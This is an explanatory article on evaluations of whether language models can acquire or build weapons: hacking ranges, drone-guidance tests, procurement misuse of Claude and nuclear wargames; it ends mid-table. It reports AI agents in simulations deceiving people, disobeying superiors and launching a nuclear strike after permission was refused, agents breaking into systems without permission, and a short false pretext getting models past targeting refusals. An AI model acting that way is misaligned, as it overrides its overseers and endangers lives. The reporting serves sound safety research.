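# Weapons acquisition evaluations: testing whether language models can gain access to weapon systems or aid weapon design

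## What counts as a weapons acquisition evaluation?

A weapons acquisition evaluation tests whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can gain access to existing weapons or help make new ones. AI companies run these tests on new models, usually before release, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. The companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it.

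The definition of weapons acquisition comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. A model has this capability if it can "gain access to existing weapons systems or contribute to building new weapons". The paper lists it among nine capabilities that could make a general-purpose model dangerous, along with others such as cyber-offense, deception and long-horizon planning. The paper addresses harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the outbreak of a war between states.

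That sentence joins two abilities that have little in common. Gaining access means getting possession or control of an existing weapon, for instance by breaking into the computers that operate it, stealing it or buying it illegally. Contributing to building means supplying design work, knowledge or troubleshooting for a new weapon. Shevlane and colleagues' examples are all about building. A model could assemble a biological weapon with human help, give a person workable instructions for doing so, or make or greatly assist a scientific discovery behind a new kind of weapon. They give no example of access, so anyone testing for it must first decide what it would look like.

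*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) sets a qualitative bar for how much help counts as a contribution: instructions have to be "actionable", and help with discoveries has to be significant. The model does not have to do everything itself. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, a shorter account for general readers, Shevlane (2023) explains that the user, hired workers or other AI systems can supply what the model lacks. A model can therefore have the capability even if it cannot do physical work and has no laboratory. Shevlane also shortens the definition to "design or acquire weapons", where "acquire" means only obtaining them, whereas "acquisition" in the category's name also covers making them.

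Defence ministries use "weapons acquisition" differently, to mean procurement, which is how governments specify, order and pay for arms. The evaluations covered here do not test whether AI can help officials buy arms more cheaply.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Weapons acquisition evaluations are dangerous capability evaluations, which test what a model could do to cause or contribute to serious harm, whether or not it would choose to. Shevlane and colleagues (2023) distinguished these from propensity evaluations, which they called "alignment evaluations" and which test what a model tends to do when it has the means and the opportunity.

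A model's capability for harm and its propensity to misbehave can vary separately. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a model may be dangerous because it obediently helps a malicious user, while another may break rules in an attempt to be helpful and pose no great danger. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that doesn't depend on propensity, under which a model counts as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its own aims go wrong.

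A safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop harmful requests, not what the model is capable of. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind connects the two kinds of test. Capability evaluations show whether a model needs protections, and once those are in place, testers attack them to find out whether they suffice. Testers may do much the same thing both times, trying to get harmful work out of the model, so the meaning of the result depends on whether the protections were on. If a protected model refuses every question about weapons, the safeguards have worked, but a tester who marks each refusal as a wrong answer will conclude that the model knows nothing.

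A test by Vals AI, an American evaluation firm, shows that a model's willingness to pick military targets can differ widely from its skill at identifying them. Its researchers gave models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to draw boxes around the military targets. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73 per cent of responses to a plain request and its Opus 5.5 did so in 71 per cent, and the researchers never encountered an automated filter that blocked a response. Opus 5.5 also marked medics and their ambulances as targets, and in one scene it marked 14 different civilians, so these compliance rates don't show that the models are good at targeting. A model that refused every request might still have the skill.

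### From a score to a danger

A score means little for safety without a threat model, a stated account of who would cause the harm, with what resources and by which steps. Musheno pictures a threat model as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as money, staff, materials, equipment and expertise, and a language model can add some of the missing rungs. The same language model poses different risks depending on who uses it. One that explains uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges or fissile material, so an ordinary person stays about as far from a nuclear weapon as before. A state with trained scientists and civilian reactors starts much higher on the ladder, and the same explanation might matter more to it.

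Testers cannot let a model help somebody build a real weapon, so they use a proxy task, a safer task from which they infer ability at the dangerous one. A model might guide a simulated drone, or troubleshoot an experiment with a harmless organism. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European AI law, OpenAI explains that some evaluations can help to rule out a dangerous level of ability, but that a pass does not establish that the model has reached it. That makes sense if the proxy is an easier version of the real task, or one part of it, because a model that fails the proxy will presumably fail the real task too. It makes less sense if the proxy demands something that the real task does not, or if the testers did not try very hard. Shah and colleagues warn that, with their own method, it would be naive to conclude that outsiders cannot do harm because the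 testers could not do harm in a proxy task, since a determined attacker may put in far more effort.

Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. Most threat models need an estimate of uplift, which depends heavily on the alternative chosen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the capabilities the company tracks and how it will respond to them, measures uplift against unlimited access to the tools that existed in 2021, before the present generation of chatbots. By that measure, a new model's uplift includes all the help that earlier models already gave. Other evaluators prefer to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond the tools and models already available. By that measure, each new release may add very little even while the total help keeps growing. An uplift result is therefore incomplete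 unless the tester names the comparison.

CBRN, an abbreviation used throughout the field, stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and describes weapons or materials. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

### What each kind of test observes

The easiest format to run is a set of written questions with known answers. Testers can run hundreds of them overnight and repeat them on every new model. They can see whether the model produces the right text, but for laboratory work this leaves out tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and written instructions don't fully convey. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that leading models beat expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests in 2025. Musheno cites this finding but still considers physical materials and laboratory access the main constraint.

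In expert probing, specialists question the model at length and judge its answers. Testers often call this red teaming, but they also use that term for attacks on safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues report that before GPT-4's release in 2023, OpenAI and its outside testers examined whether the model could purchase certain chemical compounds. This was one of the earliest published tests even loosely related to weapons acquisition. OpenAI now uses expert red teaming to check the findings of its automated tests. A specialist can spot subtle errors that a quiz would miss, but also knows what to ask and which answers to discard, which a novice would not. Expert probing therefore measures the quality of the answers directly, but gives only indirect evidence of what a less skilled person could do with them.

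Agent tasks go further, because the model has to act rather than advise. The tester gives it a goal and some tools, and lets it work through many steps by itself. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes one such test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models. The models wrote flight software for a simulated drone, tried it out in the simulator, read the flight data and revised the code within a fixed number of launches. The simulator measured how close the drone came to its target, and nobody graded the code by reading it. A good result is strong evidence that the software works in the simulator, but it doesn't show whether the software would work on a battlefield. Anthropic calls the lack of hardware testing a clear limitation. The company also argues that the scores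 understate what a motivated person could achieve, since the models had no internet access and no human partner. Both points seem right, so the scores could overstate or understate the real-world risk.

Only trials with human participants measure uplift directly. Researchers give some people a model and others only the internet, set both groups the same task and compare how they do. The outcome depends a lot on the task. Musheno cites one study in which non-experts with a model were much more likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol, and another in which participants had to carry out the laboratory work themselves and the model made no significant difference to how many completed it. Trials of laboratory work are slow and expensive, and by the time researchers publish one, developers have usually released newer models than those tested.

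### Sorting the tests

A test counts as a weapons acquisition evaluation if the ability it measures would bring somebody closer to having a weapon. The format doesn't matter, so a quiz can qualify, as can a trial with hundreds of people. Six examples, sorted by the 2023 definition, show what the category includes and excludes.

| Test | What it observes | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
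| Drone-guidance coding task | Whether software written by the model steers a simulated drone to its target | Yes | The model supplies a working part of a weapon, though only in simulation |
| Laboratory troubleshooting quiz | Whether the model can find what went wrong in an experiment described on paper | In part | The skill would help a weapon-maker, but ordinary researchers need it too, and a quiz leaves out materials and handwork |
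| Network intrusion exercise | Whether the model can break into a practice computer network | In part | It bears on access if the network stands in for a weapon system; otherwise it is a general test of cyber-offense |
| Jailbreak test | Whether a prompt can get past a model's refusals and filters | No | It is a safeguard test, and the model may have little to offer once the refusals are gone |
| Nuclear-policy questionnaire | Which policies the model favours in a crisis or an arms-control dispute | No | It is a propensity test; recommending a weapon is different from being able to build or obtain one |
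| Photo-geolocation task | How close the model comes to the place where a photograph was taken | No | It may help to find a target, but nobody gains or builds a weapon by it |

Some of these placements are debatable. The drone task fits the wording of the definition closely, since guidance software clearly contributes to a new weapon. But one small drone cannot kill tens of thousands of people, and Shevlane and colleagues wrote their list with extreme harm in mind, so a strict reader could exclude the task. It seems better to include it and report the scale of harm separately, because the number of deaths depends on how many drones somebody can build and launch, which the coding test was not designed to measure.

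*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a questionnaire from researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, is easy to mistake for a weapons acquisition evaluation. It has 25 scenarios under the heading "proliferation", which normally means the spread of nuclear weapons. The scenarios test which choices a model makes on policy questions, and a model could do badly on all of them without knowing how to build a nuclear weapon.

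Photo-geolocation falls outside the 2023 definition, which covers having a weapon, because finding a person is a step in using one. Anthropic likewise separates intelligence targeting from weapons development. Photo-geolocation is still the hardest capability to leave out, because its military use is obvious and the results are striking. Anthropic's team gave models Flickr photographs with the location data hidden and asked them to work out where each was taken without search tools. Across 6,000 photographs, the median error of Claude Mythos Preview was 37 kilometres. In published results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street scene is, the median error of players in the top division was 151 kilometres. The comparison is rough, because the pictures were different and the GeoGuessr players could move around in the scene, but it suggests that the model is better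 at this than nearly all humans.

Drone-Bench, a benchmark built by Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, is a borderline case. A model has to locate something with a flying drone and follow it, as in aerial surveillance. The task doesn't include a strike, but much of the skill would carry over to a drone that did strike, so whether the benchmark counts depends on the threat model used.

### How the category came apart

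OpenAI has no category named weapons acquisition. Its 2025 framework divides what the 2023 definition covers among several categories and omits part of it. OpenAI gives the closest attention to three "tracked" categories, which it tests at every covered release: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological capabilities are a "research" category, meaning OpenAI is still working out how to model and measure the threat. Conventional weapons are in neither list.

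OpenAI adds a risk to its tracked list only if it meets five conditions. The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Evaluators must be able to measure the capability. The harm must reach that severity, must not have been possible with older tools, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't say why it leaves out conventional weapons, but these conditions may explain it. Armed groups could already kill people with drones and explosives in 2021, and a single attack seldom killed thousands.

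Secrecy limits how companies can test models' knowledge of nuclear weapons. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that the knowledge needed for a working bomb is extensive and classified, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A company can use published work to write a thorough quiz on laboratory biology but not on warhead design, and a thorough quiz on warhead design would itself be a hazard.

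Chemical weapons share a category with biological weapons, but in practice they get less attention. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations because the possible harm is greater, and uses them as the indicator for the whole category. This works as long as models' biological and chemical abilities rise together. If a model became dangerous in chemistry while still mediocre in biology, the indicator would be slow to show it.

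Access to existing weapons now gets the least coverage, in a few scattered phrases. OpenAI lists the hacking of military systems among the dangers of its highest cyber level, one of the capability thresholds at which it requires stronger action. The nuclear research category covers "access to" a nuclear threat as well as its development. In the governance framework, where all CBRN risks form a single category, OpenAI includes the "acquisition" of weapons and materials alongside their design, release and use. Only hacking has a well-developed set of tests, and those tests concern computer systems in general. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed its model Astra at the highest cyber level because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That ability is relevant to weapons that depend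 on such systems, but not to a weapon in a locked store, which a thief would reach by deceiving a guard or bribing a supplier.

Published measurements for conventional weapons followed actual misuse, whereas developers began testing for biological weapons based on a forecast. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its threat-intelligence staff had caught people using Claude for surveillance and weapons development, and that it had since added classifiers, automated filters that detect and block such requests. The drone tests accompanied that report. According to NDTV, Anthropic announced rules on 8 October against using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control, or to weaponise drones.

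These boundaries may not last. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Shevlane and colleagues had already warned that the most dangerous cases will probably combine several capabilities, a problem that new headings alone would not solve. Somebody trying to obtain a weapon might need a model to plan over months, deceive a seller, get into a database and explain why a piece of equipment keeps failing. Each ability could fall a little short of alarming when tested separately, and no one would have tested them together.

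## Can a model gain access to weapons that already exist?

Somebody who wants an existing weapon can break into the computers that control it, buy or divert it, or misuse one that is already in their charge. A language model could try any of these itself or help a person do so. Researchers have often measured how well models break into networks, but apparently never on a weapon. There is one well-documented case of misuse involving purchases, and hardly any testing. Researchers have studied unauthorised use only in simulations, and several of the best-known ones measure something other than unauthorised use.

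### Breaking into a weapon system

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a language model tried to break into a real weapon system or a replica of one. Governments may have run such tests in secret. The public evidence comes from proxy tasks, most of which target something like an ordinary company's computer network.

The simplest proxy is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each challenge tests particular skills in isolation, and models have quickly become better at these challenges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model succeeded 73 per cent of the time at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

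A real attack requires many such skills in the right order. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model has to exploit one weakness to reach the next. The attacker already has a foothold in the network at the start, so the ranges don't test whether a model can get one.

The range with the most published results is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The model has to explore the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar software operates. The testers group the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones and give a model partial credit for how far it gets. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

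AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in a factory or power station. It has seven steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Cooling Tower is the better of the two ranges as a stand-in for a weapon, because the attacker has to get from office computers to a physical machine.

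| Model | The Last Ones, attempts completed | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The two Mythos versions are checkpoints, snapshots of one model at different stages of its training. AISI published the later results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts, three completions are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The average number of steps completed is more informative about the attempts that fell short. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22.

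GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos version both failed on Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Neither properly attempted to attack the control system, so AISI cautioned against concluding that Mythos was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer Mythos version completed Cooling Tower three times, the first completions by any model in AISI's tests.

The ranges probably make models look more dangerous than they are. The networks are small, a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and nobody defends the networks, whereas people presumably monitor a military network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, and says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

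The scores also understate what models can do, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could buy more and longer attempts. Results showing that models fail also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend.

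The security company Irregular has tested models on more realistic targets. Its FrontierCyber suite has a model attack current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate on the easy challenges of 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. These results matter for weapons to the extent that armed forces use commercial parts, which they often do. But a commercial product by itself is very different from a weapon system with its own network and crew.

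Safeguards on the leading models cannot fully contain this ability, because open-weight models follow after a delay. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months, and the gap was smaller in its later tests. AISI warned that those later results cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

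### The test on classified systems

At a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner named General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, as his source.

Later that month, an unnamed US official gave a more limited account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours during a joint testing exercise by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them within that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

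The two accounts do not directly contradict each other. The official said only that finding a flaw quickly is different from using it quickly, not that Mythos failed to exploit what it found. But Warner claimed much more with the words "broke into" and "almost all". Neither source is strong, because Warner was repeating what a general had told him and the other account depends on one anonymous person. It seems safest to believe what both accounts support, which is that Mythos found real weaknesses in some classified systems within hours.

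Even this result is hard to translate into a level of risk. As The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out, the agencies were testing their own defences, and nobody claims that an outsider got in. A foreign attacker might not have been able to reach the systems they tested. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have disclosed which systems these were, how much access or human help the model had, how serious the flaws were, or how many reported flaws turned out to be harmless.

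There is also no public indication that any of the systems controlled a weapon. A system is classified if it holds secret information, and such systems can include email servers and personnel databases as well as those in command centres. Even if Warner's version is entirely correct, it does not establish that Mythos could operate a missile.

The marginal risk may also be smaller than the headlines suggest. More than 100 cybersecurity experts wrote to the US government that the Mythos models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to the Associated Press. They had an interest in the outcome, since they were arguing against restrictions on Anthropic's models and many use AI models in their own security work. Their point still matters for threat models, because an attacker who can't get Mythos may be able to do much the same with something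 else.

### From a network to a weapon

An intruder who takes over a military network may still face several barriers to using a weapon. Some weapons are on networks that aren't connected to the internet, so a remote attacker needs an insider or some other means of physical access. Many also depend on specialised hardware and software with no public documentation, where experience with office servers may be of little use. Firing may require codes or the agreement of more than one person, which an administrator's password doesn't provide. Physical custody is probably the hardest barrier to overcome from a distance, because soldiers guard, load and maintain the weapon, and can disconnect it if it behaves strangely.

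AISI's ranges cover very little of this. Cooling Tower involves specialised control equipment, but both ranges start with the attacker inside the network, and neither was designed to reproduce launch procedures or physical guards. A model that completed both ranges every time would show that it can do the part of the job most like ordinary hacking.

Past security tests give some reason to doubt that military systems are much harder to hack than civilian ones. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the Defense Department's cybersecurity tests of weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017. The department's human testers had routinely found serious vulnerabilities, and had taken control of systems with fairly simple tools while staying largely unnoticed. In one case, a team of two got into a weapon system within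 an hour and had full control of it within a day. Officials in charge of the weapons still told the auditors that their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

The review predates modern language models, and the department has had years to fix what its testers found. The testers also had permission, so they avoided some of the obstacles a foreign attacker would face. But isolation and unusual hardware did not stop two competent people in the best-known example from 2018. A model with comparable skills might do as well if given the same starting point, though this is a guess because there is no public test.

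Attackers can also benefit from breaking into a defence company without gaining control of a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used Claude at every stage of its operations against governments and defence firms. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built. The group gained knowledge useful for copying or countering an existing weapon technology, but it did not gain a working drone.

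Skilled people misused Claude and chose the targets themselves, so this case can't be scored like a test. Anthropic argues that AI made the group faster, and describes software agents that rebuilt the group's hacking tools whenever security products detected them. How much the group would have stolen without Claude is unknown.

### Buying or diverting weapons and components

The best public evidence on purchasing comes from another case in the same report. A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The goods included magnetic sensors, several thousand space-grade solar wafers, oxygen systems for aircrew, and IT and encryption systems. The same user also secured a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

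Claude did most of the paperwork. It looked for suppliers and intermediaries, drafted requests for quotes in three languages, and wrote specifications for government tenders. The emails concealed the final recipient of the goods. In briefings to a director, which Claude also drafted, the user openly said the purpose was to get around European trade controls. Using browser automation software, Claude also collected prices for roughly 40 items per tender and kept the spreadsheets up to date, work a clerk would otherwise have done.

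None of the goods the user tried to buy was a finished weapon, and Anthropic does not report that any of them ended up in one. For some orders, Anthropic could not confirm that the end customer had any connection to the Russian government or defence industry. The user had an employer, customers, money and apparently some experience of the trade. This person was therefore already high on the ladder that Musheno uses to picture a threat model, and Claude mainly saved time.

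Saving time can still matter a lot, because procurement under sanctions involves many dead ends, and a buyer who can send ten times as many enquiries will probably find more willing sellers. The case doesn't show how large this effect is, because nobody knows how well the same office would have done with search engines and a translator.

The case also illustrates a problem for safeguards, because asking for a quote, a tender document or a list of suppliers is normal office work, whereas asking for a recipe or a warhead design looks suspicious by itself. Anthropic says this makes procurement particularly hard to detect. A safeguard test that sends a model one dangerous question at a time would miss this problem. The tester would have to check whether monitoring can connect dozens of ordinary requests from one account.

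Anthropic describes a related case from China in which the user wanted information about a weapon rather than the weapon itself. The user ran a three-person team that wrote defence intelligence reports, and used Claude to study a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon and trace its component suppliers from public sources. A buyer would also need to know who makes a part and who owns the maker, but the aim here was to copy the weapon or defend against it.

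There seem to be no published agent tests in which a model tries to buy a weapon or a controlled component from start to finish. The 2023 check on whether GPT-4 could purchase certain chemical compounds was an early, related test. Testers could build a better one by giving an agent a budget and a list of items to buy, setting up mock sellers and a mock export-control office, and counting how often a seller accepts an order that it should refuse. The sellers would be the weak point. If other language models played them, they might be easier to fool than an experienced sales manager. Having the agent contact real companies instead would mean attempting the purchases that the testers want to prevent.

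A model would also need people for the last stage of a purchase. Someone has to own the bank account, sign for the delivery and store the goods. Illegal sellers of finished weapons may insist on meeting the buyer. A model could hire or deceive people to do these things, but that would require persuasion and planning over weeks. No public test has combined these skills with a weapons purchase.

### Using a weapon without permission

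In the remaining route, somebody has already put the model in charge of a weapon, so it doesn't need to steal or buy one. Whether it will use the weapon without permission is mostly a question of propensity. This scenario is becoming less hypothetical, since one of the weapons cases in Anthropic's report concerned a Russia-based team that designed attack drones with a small onboard language model able to choose targets and order detonation without a human.

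The most direct test is *Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models. Each model acted as an autonomous agent in a high-stakes scenario involving CBRN risks. The scenarios create a conflict between being helpful, harmless and honest, three aims that developers train into models. For an agent trying to complete its mission, the most effective action may be catastrophic. The three-stage framework is meant to let the dangerous choice come up naturally instead of pushing the agent towards it.

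Xu and colleagues found that agents could choose catastrophic actions and deceive people without anyone deliberately inducing them to. Models with stronger reasoning often behaved worse. Some agents disobeyed direct commands. In some runs, the researchers withdrew an agent's authority to act by itself, and the agent asked for permission to launch a nuclear strike. Its superiors refused, but it launched the strike anyway.

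That is unauthorised use, and it is hard to explain as a misunderstanding because a superior had refused permission. But it is weak evidence of how well a real weapon would resist such use. The weapon existed only as text, and the launch command still worked after the agent had lost its authority. In a real system, the loss of authority would ideally come with a technical lock that the agent would have to get past. Xu and colleagues tested whether models would disobey, not whether they could defeat a lock. A model might also treat an obviously fictional crisis as a story and act more recklessly than it would if it believed the consequences were real.

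A fuller test would combine this design with a cyber range. The agent would operate a simulated weapon behind realistic access controls, receive a refusal, and have the chance to break through the controls. Nobody seems to have published such a test. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers without permission during tests. These systems were not weapons, but the break-ins show that some models will take access that no one offered.

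The drone tests by Vals AI, which showed that Anthropic's newest models mark targets on most plain requests, belong near this route but do not involve disobedience. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov describe three settings:

- In target identification, the box-drawing task, the frames came from a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The researchers built it as a 3D scene with soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances, and placed almost 200 camera views in it.
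- In the battlefield survey, a model looked at one drone image after another and reported whether people were visible. After a positive report it saw the same place following a strike, often with casualties.
- In the satellite test, models marked and prioritised targets in real images of Minab, an Iranian city where a school stands next to a military complex.

The Russian technology site CNews reported in *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) that the tests covered 14 models, most of which continued the survey after seeing dead people. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stopped after a few steps, but both continued to the end when the researchers added a short false pretext. In target identification, the same pretext raised the share of Astra's responses that marked at least one target from 6 to 92 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's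 Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*.

The satellite test included the school in Minab that a US strike hit in February 2026, killing more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials without being given any pretext. OpenAI's models marked it only when given the pretext, in up to 41 per cent of trials.

In all three settings the user asked for the information, so a model that complied was following instructions. Vals AI therefore tested the danger that a person who has a drone will misuse a model to help direct it. Jaff and Ozerov did not ask the models to decide on strikes, which they say models typically refuse to do, and did not measure targeting accuracy or how well a model would perform in a deployed weapon.

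The school result is hard to interpret without a measure of accuracy. A model that marks a school may be willing to target children, or it may have failed to recognise the building. Both would be terrible in a real weapon, but they need different remedies. The trend over time is also hard to interpret. NDTV reports that the share of satellite responses with a marked target rose from 6 per cent for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to 92 per cent for Opus 5.5, while the share for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent. The researchers connect Anthropic's rise to a new version of the document that sets out how Claude should behave, which no longer emphasises peacefulness as the earlier version did. That may be right, but newer models also tend to be better at reading images, so they may mark more targets because they recognise more objects.

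These results could change quickly. Vals AI told the main developers about its findings on 1 November and waited about two weeks before publishing. Anthropic called the outcomes "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards. According to CNews, OpenAI said it was working on updates to handle such requests, including disguised ones.

### Why wargames do not test access

In several widely reported experiments, language models play war games in which they can use nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put models in charge of invented countries and recorded the models' actions over 14 turns. Every model they tested escalated at some point, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases it ended in nuclear strikes.

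In a more recent wargame, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing states in a nuclear crisis. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in nearly all the simulations. Claude won 67 per cent of its games.

The rules of the game give the model nuclear weapons at the start, so results like these are not evidence that models could acquire them. The model plays a head of state who owns an arsenal and may lawfully order its use, and it launches by choosing from a list of actions. It doesn't have to break into a network, persuade a seller or disobey a superior. Launching in every game would show poor judgement, or perhaps a cold reading of the incentives, but the launch rate doesn't measure hacking ability, which could be excellent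 even in a model that never launched.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* shows the same separation more clearly because it doesn't involve a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios on escalation, arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country that the model advises and adding sentences that frame the situation. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In an escalation scenario, for example, the model chooses between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. There is no correct answer, so the score describes what a model tends to recommend.

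In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, and nearly all of these recommendations were threats. GLM, a Chinese model, had the highest overall rate and recommended a nuclear threat in 22 per cent of responses. Google's Gemini was the most likely to recommend actual use, though in only 1.9 per cent of responses, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

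The recommendations depended heavily on which country the models were advising. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Sentences that increased the pressure towards a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points. The benchmark can't show whether the difference between countries is a bias or a reasonable response to their different positions.

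In the proliferation scenarios, where a government decides whether to pursue nuclear weapons, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between any two of the eight models, although they differ greatly in technical skill. On average, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, so a single run would be a poor basis for describing even a model's judgement.

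## Can a model engineer conventional weapons?

Conventional weapons, such as missiles, bombs and armed drones, are those that aren't chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. A language model can't build the hardware, but many of these weapons need software to steer them, and models are good at writing software. The main public test of this ability is a set of simulated drone tasks that Anthropic published in September 2026. The strongest models wrote working software for the easy versions of every task but mostly failed at the hardest versions. Anthropic published the results alongside reports of people who had used Claude to develop real weapons, so readers can compare the test results with actual use.

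### How the drone tests work

The model receives a written brief, a workspace with common programming libraries, and a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. It writes flight software and launches the drone. The simulator returns the data an engineer would collect from a test flight: the outcome, the flight path, the sensor readings and pictures from the onboard camera. The model revises its software and launches again until it has used all its launches. It gets 15 for the task of dropping a payload, and 12 each for the tasks of reaching a vehicle and navigating without reliable GPS.

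A trial is one run through the whole budget, and Anthropic ran five to ten trials for each difficulty setting. The simulator includes wind and sensor noise, and it changes the details of every launch so that a model can't memorise one scenario. All the models get the same set of randomised launches, which makes the comparison fairer. The models choose their own approach, and the scores come entirely from measurements in the simulator, such as the final distance to the target.

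Anthropic tested four of its own models (Claude Opus 5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5) and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### Reaching a vehicle

The first task imitates the last few hundred metres of an attack by a one-way drone, which carries its explosive into the target. On some drones now used in Ukraine, a human operator selects the target and software takes over for this last stretch, where jamming can cut the operator's video link. In the simulation, the drone starts in the air 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle on a road. A box marks the vehicle in the first camera picture only, and the software has 90 seconds to fly the drone into the vehicle.

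Anthropic made the task harder in three ways. The vehicle could be parked, drive steadily, vary its speed or evade the drone. Its colour ranged from bright red and white to camouflage. The surroundings ranged from open roadsides to clutter, rows of trees and parked decoys. The score is the strike rate, the share of launches in which the drone hits the vehicle.

| Model | Parked, easy to see | Moving at road speed | Low-contrast colour | All nine settings |
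|---|---|---|---|---|
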